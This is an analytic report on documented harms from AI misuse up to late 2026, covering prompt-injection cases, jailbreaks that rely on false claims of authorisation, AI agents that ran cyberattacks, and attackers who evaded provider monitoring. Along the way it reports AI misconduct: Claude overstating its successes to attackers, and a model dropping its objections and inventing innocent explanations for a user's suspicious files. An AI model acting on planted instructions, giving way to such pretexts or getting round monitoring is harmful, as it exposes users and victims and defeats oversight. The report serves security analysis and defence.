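As of December 2026, no chatbot was publicly known to have helped in a biological attack. This is weak evidence about how much the risk has changed, because such attacks were already very rare. For example, if chatbots had doubled the chance of an attack from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of three years without one would have fallen only from about 97% to 94%.

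The absence of an attack doesn't show whether Amodei was right about what unguarded models could do, because the companies added guardrails before the period he forecast had ended. The evidence from 2025 suggests that his forecast was too early for novices. Anthropic is uncertain about its newer models, so he may or may not have been wrong about people with training.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that reassuring assessments give too much weight to "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The example shows that a determined person can learn more alone than experts might expect. But virology requires different skills from chemistry, and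 the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial mostly failed even with a model to advise them. Their failure is more reassuring about the average beginner than about the rare person willing to keep trying for years.

Models may also become more useful when people connect them to other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warns that agents combined with specialised biology programs may have capabilities that tests of either alone would miss. The 2025 laboratory trial measured what novices could do with a language model's advice, so its result may not apply to an agent that runs those programs itself.

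## Assistants hijacked by hidden instructions

In the cases so far, people misused a model they were operating themselves. In 2023, security researchers also warned of attacks that harm a model's user through instructions planted by someone else. Such an attack can count toward the broad total but not the narrow one.

### The warning of February 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues called this "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023 and later revised to cover GPT-4. Companies were connecting language models to search engines and email, so anyone who could put text where a model would read it could try to control the model without access to the victim's computer or account.

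The researchers expected attackers to use hidden instructions to steal data, commit fraud, spread malware, slant answers and make assistants useless. They tested examples on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and mock applications they built.

In one Bing test, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the next day's weather. Bing answered and then, following hidden instructions, asked about the journalist's work and whether they wrote under their real name. Once Bing had a name, it offered a link that contained the name and would have passed it to the attacker. The hidden instructions were to "persuade the user without raising suspicion" but included no topics or techniques. In a mock email program, a planted message caused the assistant to forward that message to the user's contacts, where it could take over their assistants too.

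These tests showed that the attacks were possible, but the researchers didn't measure success rates. To avoid exposing the public, they planted their instructions in pages on their own computers, which Bing read through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser. Their attacks on Copilot became much weaker inside larger programs. But the hidden text was easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

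They also found that Bing ended the conversation if a user typed in a jailbreak, but this safeguard failed when the jailbreak came from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues wrote that such attacks "might cause immediate harm to users". They gave no date or number, so nobody can score this as a forecast, but "immediate" suggests that harm would come sooner than it did.

### Why email, browsers and code raised the stakes

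A hijacked chatbot without tools can do little more than mislead the person reading its answers. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what the user has connected it to.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. An email assistant often has all three, since the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies.

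A browser agent may also be signed in to the user's accounts. According to Willison, researchers at the browser maker Brave warned that an attacker could steal money or private data from a user who just asked such an agent to summarise a Reddit post. A coding agent can run commands on a programmer's computer. If the programmer publishes software, a hijacked agent may also reach everyone who installs that software.

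Removing any one of the three elements prevents data theft. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outside connections. ChatGPT can still read and follow planted instructions in this mode, but it has fewer ways to send anything to the attacker. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings didn't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

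### Flaws that researchers found first

Many of the cases that followed the 2023 warning were flaws that researchers found and reported. The best known is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot could later leak internal data while answering one of the employee's ordinary questions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

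EchoLeak was therefore a serious vulnerability with no known victim. The same is true of the flaws in the table, which are described in Willison's notes and in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Product | What planted text could make it do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Superhuman's email assistant | Send an attacker the contents of dozens of private emails | Fixed |
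| March | Snowflake's Cortex agent | Run an attacker's program | Fixed |
| April | The bank Bunq's assistant | Show a customer a personalised phishing message | Bunq worked with the testers to secure it |
| July | Claude's chat app | Reveal the user's name, home city and employer | Fixed |
| July | Microsoft's Copilot for Word | Copy the planted text into new documents | No complete fix after 144 days |

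Vissers and Van hamme tested an attack on the assistant of the bank Bunq. They sent a customer's account €0.02 and put their instructions in the payment description, which the assistant read when the customer asked about recent transactions. They work for Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents, so they had a reason to publicise the flaw, but Bunq has more than 20 million customers and the method needed no access to their phones.

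Three years before the Word flaw, Greshake and colleagues had built a self-spreading email in a mock program. By 2026 a researcher could do something similar in Word, one of the world's most widely used office programs.

Researchers kept finding new flaws as companies fixed old ones. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. These findings show that the weakness persisted, but they are little help in judging harm, because researchers look for flaws whether or not criminals are using them.

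### Attacks that criminals attempted

By the summer of 2026, criminals too were trying to hijack AI assistants with hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

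On October 22, another security firm, Sublime Security, saw an invoice fraud whose emails contained instructions that an email agent could read but a person couldn't see (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The fraud was otherwise ordinary. The senders posed as the founders or chief executives of the companies they were targeting and wrote mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for about $88,000 and a 10% discount that would soon expire.

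These are attempts, and finding hidden instructions on a website doesn't show that an agent followed them. Even if the invoice fraud had led to a confirmed loss, it would be hard to tell whether the hidden text contributed. If a financial controller believed the email and paid, the text made no difference. It would matter only if an agent had approved the invoice or summarised it in a way that made the controller trust it.

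### Cases with victims

The clearest damage from planted instructions came in early 2026 and involved Cline, a coding agent. Its developers used Claude to sort problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands while handling it. A researcher, Adnan Khan, found that instructions in a report's title could hijack Claude and eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

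Khan reported the flaw, but Cline didn't deal with it promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. OpenClaw isn't malware, and Willison was relieved that the attacker had done nothing more dangerous. Cline withdrew the release. Willison's account doesn't include the number of people who installed it or any financial loss.

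The damage was small but real, because Cline lost control of its own release. If Willison is right that the attacker used the flaw Khan had reported, the damage also depended on the planted instructions, which gave the attacker a way to get the credentials. On that basis, the case brings the broad total to three and leaves the narrow total at one.

In late May or early June 2026, reports emerged that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support chatbot. Meta had enabled the chatbot to take users through the whole account recovery process, and one video showed a hacker asking it to link someone else's account to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. The account owners were victims, but the hackers made a plain request, so the case counts toward neither total.

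Thieves stole far more, about $6.3 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports that the attack also involved an employee's compromised computer.

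An AI tool inside the company helped outsiders rob it, but this may not have been prompt injection. Thieves who control an employee's computer may be able to give the tool orders directly, as though they were the employee, without hiding instructions in anything. Binance's account, as these reports describe it, doesn't establish whether the thieves gave direct orders or planted instructions, or how much longer the theft would have taken without the tool. The case is unproven and counts toward neither total. Evidence of planted instructions could change that, making this by far the largest loss in the broad total.

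### The disaster that Willison kept predicting

Few people had warned about prompt injection as persistently as Willison. In January 2026, he admitted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) that he predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months "and every six months it doesn't happen."

Willison then made another prediction, that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" in security within a year, a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986. The comparison came from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argued that organisations get used to unsafe practices when nothing bad happens. Willison said this applied to him too, because he gave coding agents nearly unlimited access to his computer and relaxed a little each time they didn't wipe it. The worst outcome he described was a worm that would infect programmers' computers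 and add itself to the software they published.

Cline's case resembled this on a small scale. Planted instructions hijacked a coding agent, and a tampered package reached the public, but it didn't spread by itself or do much damage. Willison evidently didn't think it was the disaster he had predicted. He wrote about Cline in March, and in May he referred to a disaster "that we still haven't seen". In August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

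Willison's description of the weakness has held up much better than his dates. As of early December, his forecast had a few weeks left, and no known case clearly fulfilled it. The Binance case was big enough, but nobody has shown that it was this kind of attack. A disaster before the deadline wouldn't show that he was good at timing it, because someone who renews a forecast every six months will eventually be right if the event ever happens.

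On Lenny's Podcast in December 2025, Sander Schulhoff, who ran the first prompt injection competition, explained why he thought the expected attack hadn't happened. According to the episode's page, Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he believed people had been lucky to see so little harm, and only because agents weren't yet capable enough to do real damage. In the transcript, Lenny's Podcast's *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, the host attributes a second explanation, that few people were using such systems yet, to Alex Komoroske, who has worked at Stripe and Google.

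Agents became much more capable in 2026. If only their limited abilities had been preventing harm, there should have been much more harm by December. There was some at Cline and possibly at Binance, but there was no documented wave of people losing money or data to planted instructions. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since a hijacked assistant can leak a file and still give its user a normal answer.

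Schulhoff's explanation leaves out that models could also become harder to hijack. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of prompt injection attacks in a test with safeguards on, and Willison called one attack in ten succeeding "really bad". In July 2026, a firm Anthropic had hired made 720 attempts to hijack three newer models in its coding agent, and none worked. In a public challenge that Willison described in June, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all failed.

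Those results are encouraging, but the 720 attempts used only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can change their approach when one fails. Schulhoff complains in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that tests with fixed attacks make defences look much better than they are. He and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic tested attacks that adapted to each defence, and they found all the defences they tried "extremely breakable".

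In August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that he said worked 80% of the time, even with the agent's new protection on. Claude downloaded a harmful file and ran it without noticing what it would do. This wasn't strictly a prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker. In a few runs, Claude spotted the malware and tried to stop it, but the protection blocked its command.

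In a test of agents that handle money, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got nine of ten leading models to lift spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

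## Extortion and espionage run through Claude in 2025

The attackers in the two cases that changed the discussion in 2025 were Claude's own users, who lied to it about the purpose of their work rather than planting hidden text. Both attacks used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### One hacker and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The Japan Times (2025) reported the number without the word "potentially". According to Gizmodo, the operation lasted more than three months, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's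 head of threat intelligence, said it appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States.

The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic mentions occasional higher demands. It is unclear how many victims paid. But the hacker had stolen social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents, so the theft did damage even if nobody paid.

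Claude Code carried out much of the operation. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, helped collect passwords during break-ins, and wrote and disguised malware. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote a separate ransom note for each victim. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing people named in it.

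The hacker probably wasn't a beginner. Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions before it starts work, and the hacker had filled this file with detailed attack methods. Anthropic says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into a network and which data to take.

The same file falsely claimed that the hacker was testing networks under official support contracts. This cover story explains only part of what Claude did, because security testers scan networks and try passwords but don't send ransom notes. Either the lie also made Claude less likely to refuse what came later, or the safeguards failed on the ransom notes without any trick. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude refused any requests. The sample instructions and notes it published are simulations, so outsiders can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

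Another case in the August report caused harm without any obvious need for a jailbreak. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies to raise money for the regime. Anthropic thought they could not do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. Web development and other programming, which Claude helps anyone with, made up 87% of their activity. Because the operatives deceived their employers rather than the model, the scheme counts toward neither total.

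### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's second disclosure, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 13, 2025), described a campaign that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

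Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four, and said the hackers had stolen sensitive information in some cases. Anthropic did not name the victims, but said the US government was not among them.

News reports both overstated and understated the attack's success. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that, according to Anthropic, the attack had ultimately been prevented.

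The group built a program that broke each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude, which carried them out with standard security tools. The table shows how Anthropic described the division of work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Named the organisation |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
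| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

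Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic wrote that each hacking campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people.

The 80–90% figure leaves out the work of building the program, which Klein told CyberScoop people had to do first and which took the most human effort. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which are a better measure of how much Claude did than of how important that work was. Anthropic's summary first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

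Claude often reported success wrongly. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them. Anthropic considers these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Whether the lie was a jailbreak

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack so that each job looked harmless alone. Anthropic's summary calls this jailbreaking, as did Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, in written testimony for a December hearing. In the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he adds that the group deceived the model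 "in some instances", which suggests that Claude did other jobs without being deceived.

On the narrow reading, it matters whether Claude would have refused without the lie. Anthropic wrote that the operators "had to convince Claude" to take part, which implies that an honest request would have failed, although the company hasn't published a refusal. Some jobs, such as looking up how a known flaw works, probably needed no pretext. But taking passwords from another company's live systems requires the owner's permission, which the operators falsely claimed to have. The campaign as a whole therefore fits the narrow reading, even if many individual requests don't.

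The campaign fits the broad reading more easily. The group spread its work over many accounts and routed its traffic through a network that hid its origin, which made the campaign harder for Anthropic's monitoring to spot. Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested immediately flagging any request to look for vulnerabilities. This would have caught the spies sooner, but it would also have flagged many people protecting their own systems. Anthropic later accepted more of these false alarms with Fable 5.

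### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers criticised the November report, mainly for omitting indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it offered defenders nothing they could act on.

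Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that other leading AI companies were among the recipients. This partly answers the complaint, since some outsiders could look for the attackers, but it didn't help anyone without such an agreement. Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators.

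Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had itself written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques and that most of the break-in attempts failed. But Anthropic thought ordinary tools made the case more worrying, because less skilled groups could assemble the same system. Beaumont's point is useful to a well-defended company, but an attacker who can try 30 organisations at once needs only a few of them to be badly defended.

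Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the group could have done with standard tools. Without that information, it is hard to judge how much difference the jailbreak made.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Anthropic did use the story to advise security teams to adopt AI, which it sells, for defence, and Graham cited the campaign in arguing that the United States should keep advanced chips from China. But the company was also admitting that its product had helped steal data from several organisations.

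Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham said they used Claude because it was better than what they had at home. The group took trouble to hide its traffic, which fits Graham's explanation better.

China denied involvement, and its foreign ministry accused Anthropic of making the claim without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic pointed to the group's infrastructure and choice of targets, and to operators who kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays. Klein said there was more that he couldn't disclose. The three-part test doesn't depend on who the attackers were.

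SC Media listed the evidence that usually supports such a claim, including technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, said in March 2026 that the attack had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). But he started from Anthropic's report, so he was interpreting it rather than confirming it independently.

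Outside evidence better supports the claim that such a campaign was possible. The Wall Street Journal reported that the security firm Volexity had seen China-backed hackers automate parts of a campaign with language models that summer. Researchers at New York University had also used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic's general account is therefore believable, but the details, including the 80–90% figure, still come only from Anthropic.

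### How the two cases do on the test

Both cases probably meet all three conditions, with different weak points.

The least certain part of the extortion case is whether the hacker needed to bypass Claude's safeguards. Anthropic describes the cover story but not what Claude would have done without it. The spies told much the same lie a few months later at most, and Anthropic says they needed it, so it probably mattered in the extortion case too. It is easier to accept that Claude made a difference, because one person could hardly have broken into so many organisations in a month, read their accounts and written each a tailored demand without help. Without Claude, there would probably have been fewer victims, or the hacker would have reached them later.

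In the espionage case, it is fairly clear that the attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards, but less clear how much difference this made. Anthropic's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team, and a state can find ten hackers. But those hackers would have had to put off other work, and the break-ins would probably have been fewer or slower, which is enough to meet the condition that the bypass made a difference.

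The attackers could have switched to another model, which might weaken both verdicts. The leading commercial models had safeguards too, so most switches would have required another jailbreak. An open-weight model with its restrictions removed would not have needed one, and the Wall Street Journal noted that hackers often use such models for that reason. Graham thought the spies chose Claude for its skill at coding and at working as an agent, and that many other models "could soon" manage such an attack. If he was right, the open-weight alternatives weren't yet good enough in September 2025.

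Based on Anthropic's account, each case counts toward both totals, which raises the narrow total from one to three and the broad total from three to five.

### What had changed since 2024

Claiming to work for a security firm was not a new kind of lie, and some of the role-play people tried on ChatGPT in 2023 was more inventive. But by 2025, a successful lie could get an agent to spend hours attacking someone else's network.

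Klein dates much of this change to 2025. He told CyberScoop that in March people misusing Claude were still copying and pasting from chat windows to build malware or phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September one group had it running most of an attack. The models had also become better at hacking. Graham testified that they had failed at most basic cybersecurity tasks two years earlier but were beating people in some competitions by 2025.

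*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of reported attacks, shows the same shift. AI carried out attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents listed for 2024 and 13 of the 80 listed for 2025. These are counts of published reports, so they also reflect how hard companies were looking. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic was looking hard enough to ban 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules.

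British government analysts had thought full automation unlikely by 2025, and it had not arrived. The espionage campaign came closer than anything reported in 2024, but people chose its targets and approved its break-ins, and Klein said it was "not fully automatic".

Both cases came to light because the attackers used Anthropic's own service. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) argues that undetected attacks are the greater worry, since Anthropic caught the espionage only because its staff were watching the platform for abuse. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the spies' method had spread beyond well-funded states to every class of attacker it investigated.

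## Break-ins carried out by AI agents in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, a hacker could give AI agents a few lines of instructions, leave them running for weeks and come back to a list of companies they had broken into. In the espionage campaign of 2025, people had still approved each break-in. Enough separate attacks with real victims came to light during 2026 to call them a wave, but there is much less evidence that jailbreaks made them possible.

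### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

On September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, the agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

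Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was able to watch the break-ins because he had been searching the web for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source program that gets several AI agents to work on one problem. He found about two dozen that hackers had left open. He didn't name the victims, but *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) identified them from the hacker's Cairn records.

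The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, according to a longer version of the story, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. In one case, they found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had got its server to run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly 30 years, said this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond a beginner with ready-made tools.

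He estimated the model fees at roughly $5,000. That is $50 for each of the 100 successful break-ins, including the fees for failed attempts, or about $4 for each site the agents tried. The total cost was somewhat higher, since these figures cover only model fees. About one attempt in twelve succeeded. At 23 hours each, the successful break-ins alone add up to about 2,300 hours of work, which would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

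Reuters could not determine the extent of any data theft. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins.

Other Cairn users did more obvious damage. One stole a large amount of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counted at least three attackers who used the program for financial theft or to keep access to victims' systems. In *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), NorForge linked more than 20 exposed control panels to probable crime, but found many others that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers.

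The agents appeared to use both Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters mentions neither a jailbreak nor a refusal. The hacker may have asked without using a jailbreak, or Cairn's instructions to its agents may have presented the job as an authorised test. The companies had to deal with real intrusions, so there was some damage. But a jailbreak is unproven, and the campaign therefore counts toward neither total.

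### Two weeks in a European telecom network

Another attacker certainly used a jailbreak, which was very long. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* that an AI agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. Researchers at Malbear Labs discovered the attack when they found the attacker's working folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder held more than 70 transcripts of the agent's sessions, along with reports the agent had written.

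The agent ran on the model DeepSeek Flash. Its jailbreak prompt, about 78,000 characters long, contained an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

Otherwise the operator wrote little, and some messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". But the operator chose which part of the network to attack and put three computers off limits. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two much older flaws, with identifiers from 2013 and 2020. When security software blocked one of its attacks, the agent changed its approach without asking. When the software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement.

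The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's account directory. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records, in a database that still had its default password. These claims are weaker evidence, because Malbear didn't say whether it had checked them with any victim. In 2025, Claude had told the Chinese spies about successes that turned out to be false, and this agent may have done the same. Malbear also didn't say how much data left the network or whether the agent had broken into all 13 organisations.

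The theft of logins and keys is enough to count as damage, and the jailbreak prompt meets the bypass condition even on the narrow reading. How much difference the prompt made is harder to judge. The best test would be to give DeepSeek Flash the same job without the prompt, and the model might well do much of the job anyway.

But the operator checked in only occasionally, so a single refusal could have stalled the agent for hours. Without the jailbreak, a few refusals seem likely over more than 70 sessions. The jailbreak therefore probably made the attack faster, which meets the difference condition. This case brings the narrow total to four and the broad total to six, though it is the least certain case in either.

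### What attackers typed

Malbear had one attacker's records, but in August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of many more. Talos had collected prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. These logs are the most direct evidence of how safeguards hold up against criminals, because they record what people typed and often how the model replied.

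The safeguards mostly worked poorly. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks, because attackers rarely needed one. They usually claimed to own the target or to have permission, and the model accepted the claim. Others described the work as a hacking contest or as a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some split a job into parts that each looked harmless, or saved a general claim of permission in files that the model read at the start of every session. Talos saw this across models and platforms, though it didn't calculate an overall refusal rate.

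In some of the logs, a user's false claim led a model to drop its objections, which meets the bypass condition even on the narrow reading. One model told a man running a bulk email operation that his messages were "phishing-adjacent". He replied that the recipients were former customers. The model then dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for files that suggested he was lying.

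Other refusals came too late. A person with little understanding of programming asked for software to flood a target with internet traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built a basic version and began refusing requests only when the user was connecting devices that turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions, probably other people's. From then on, the user had to argue with the model over every repair. Talos doesn't report an attack with the finished software, so the refusals may have helped.

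Models were also inconsistent in what they refused. One refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations the same Brazilian Portuguese-speaking user got help with password attacks just by briefly claiming to own the site. In one attack, the agent tried around 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

The best evidence of how much safeguards help comes from a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to break into small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model resisted, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. The agent copied at least one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

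The same person asked two models for much the same thing, so this case comes close to providing the comparison missing from the telecom case. The first model's safeguards worked, and the attack went ahead because the second model had none. Talos calls the second an uncensored "version", so somebody had presumably removed its safeguards. That counts as a bypass only on the broad reading, and it brings the total on that reading to seven.

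Three more of Talos's cases involve successful intrusions but don't meet the test:

- A French-speaking attacker used AI to build software that stole passwords and keys, and had files from 54 targets. Talos recovered no conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused.
- A Chinese-speaking user got recordings from what seemed to be live surveillance cameras after describing the work as a contest. The AI took more than 4,200 actions, mostly commands. Talos identifies no one whom the recordings harmed, and no refusal that the false description overcame.
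- The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. They had divided the work among more than a dozen agents and worded their instructions mildly to avoid refusals, and Talos found almost none. But it is hard to tell from such logs whether a client has authorised the work.

### Five groups that used Claude

The cyber section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes much larger thefts. It covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos.

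| Group | Targets | What the group took |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Companies including an airline, a technology provider and suppliers of business software | More than a terabyte from the technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
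| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them students | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company; names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; an AI vendor's access keys |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, of which at least 14 suffered break-ins | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions; party donor and member records |

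Otto (2026) wrote in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count of targets includes some that appeared only in the group's planning or scouting.

The thefts were often very fast. After breaking into one software supplier, a ShinyHunters affiliate took about 34 hours to steal more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work. The Russian group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

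Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these cases and explains little about how the attackers got Claude to cooperate. The omission matters because only Anthropic can see most of the conversations. In the same report, it did disclose that its safeguards had blocked many of the Yemeni rocket group's requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the Chinese-speaking hackers lied to Claude or just asked, so their cases are unproven as jailbreaks.

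The French-speaking hacktivist did get around one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring and bans. For a month, this person ran Claude entirely on stolen API keys and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Using a stolen key isn't in itself a jailbreak, but the case counts toward the broad total because fewer organisations would probably have lost data if Anthropic had spotted the hacktivist sooner.

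One of the Russian-speaking extortionist's attacks also counts only toward the broad total, but for a different reason. The extortionist planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system handed over the vendor's access keys for several AI companies' models. This was prompt injection with a real victim, since the extortionist went on to use the keys for more attacks. The extortionist then used the same method against about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did. These two cases bring the broad total to nine and leave the narrow total at four.

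### Google's report and other attacks that year

Google also had evidence that agents were doing more of criminals' work. Its analysts described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider's report on Google's update for the third quarter of 2026.

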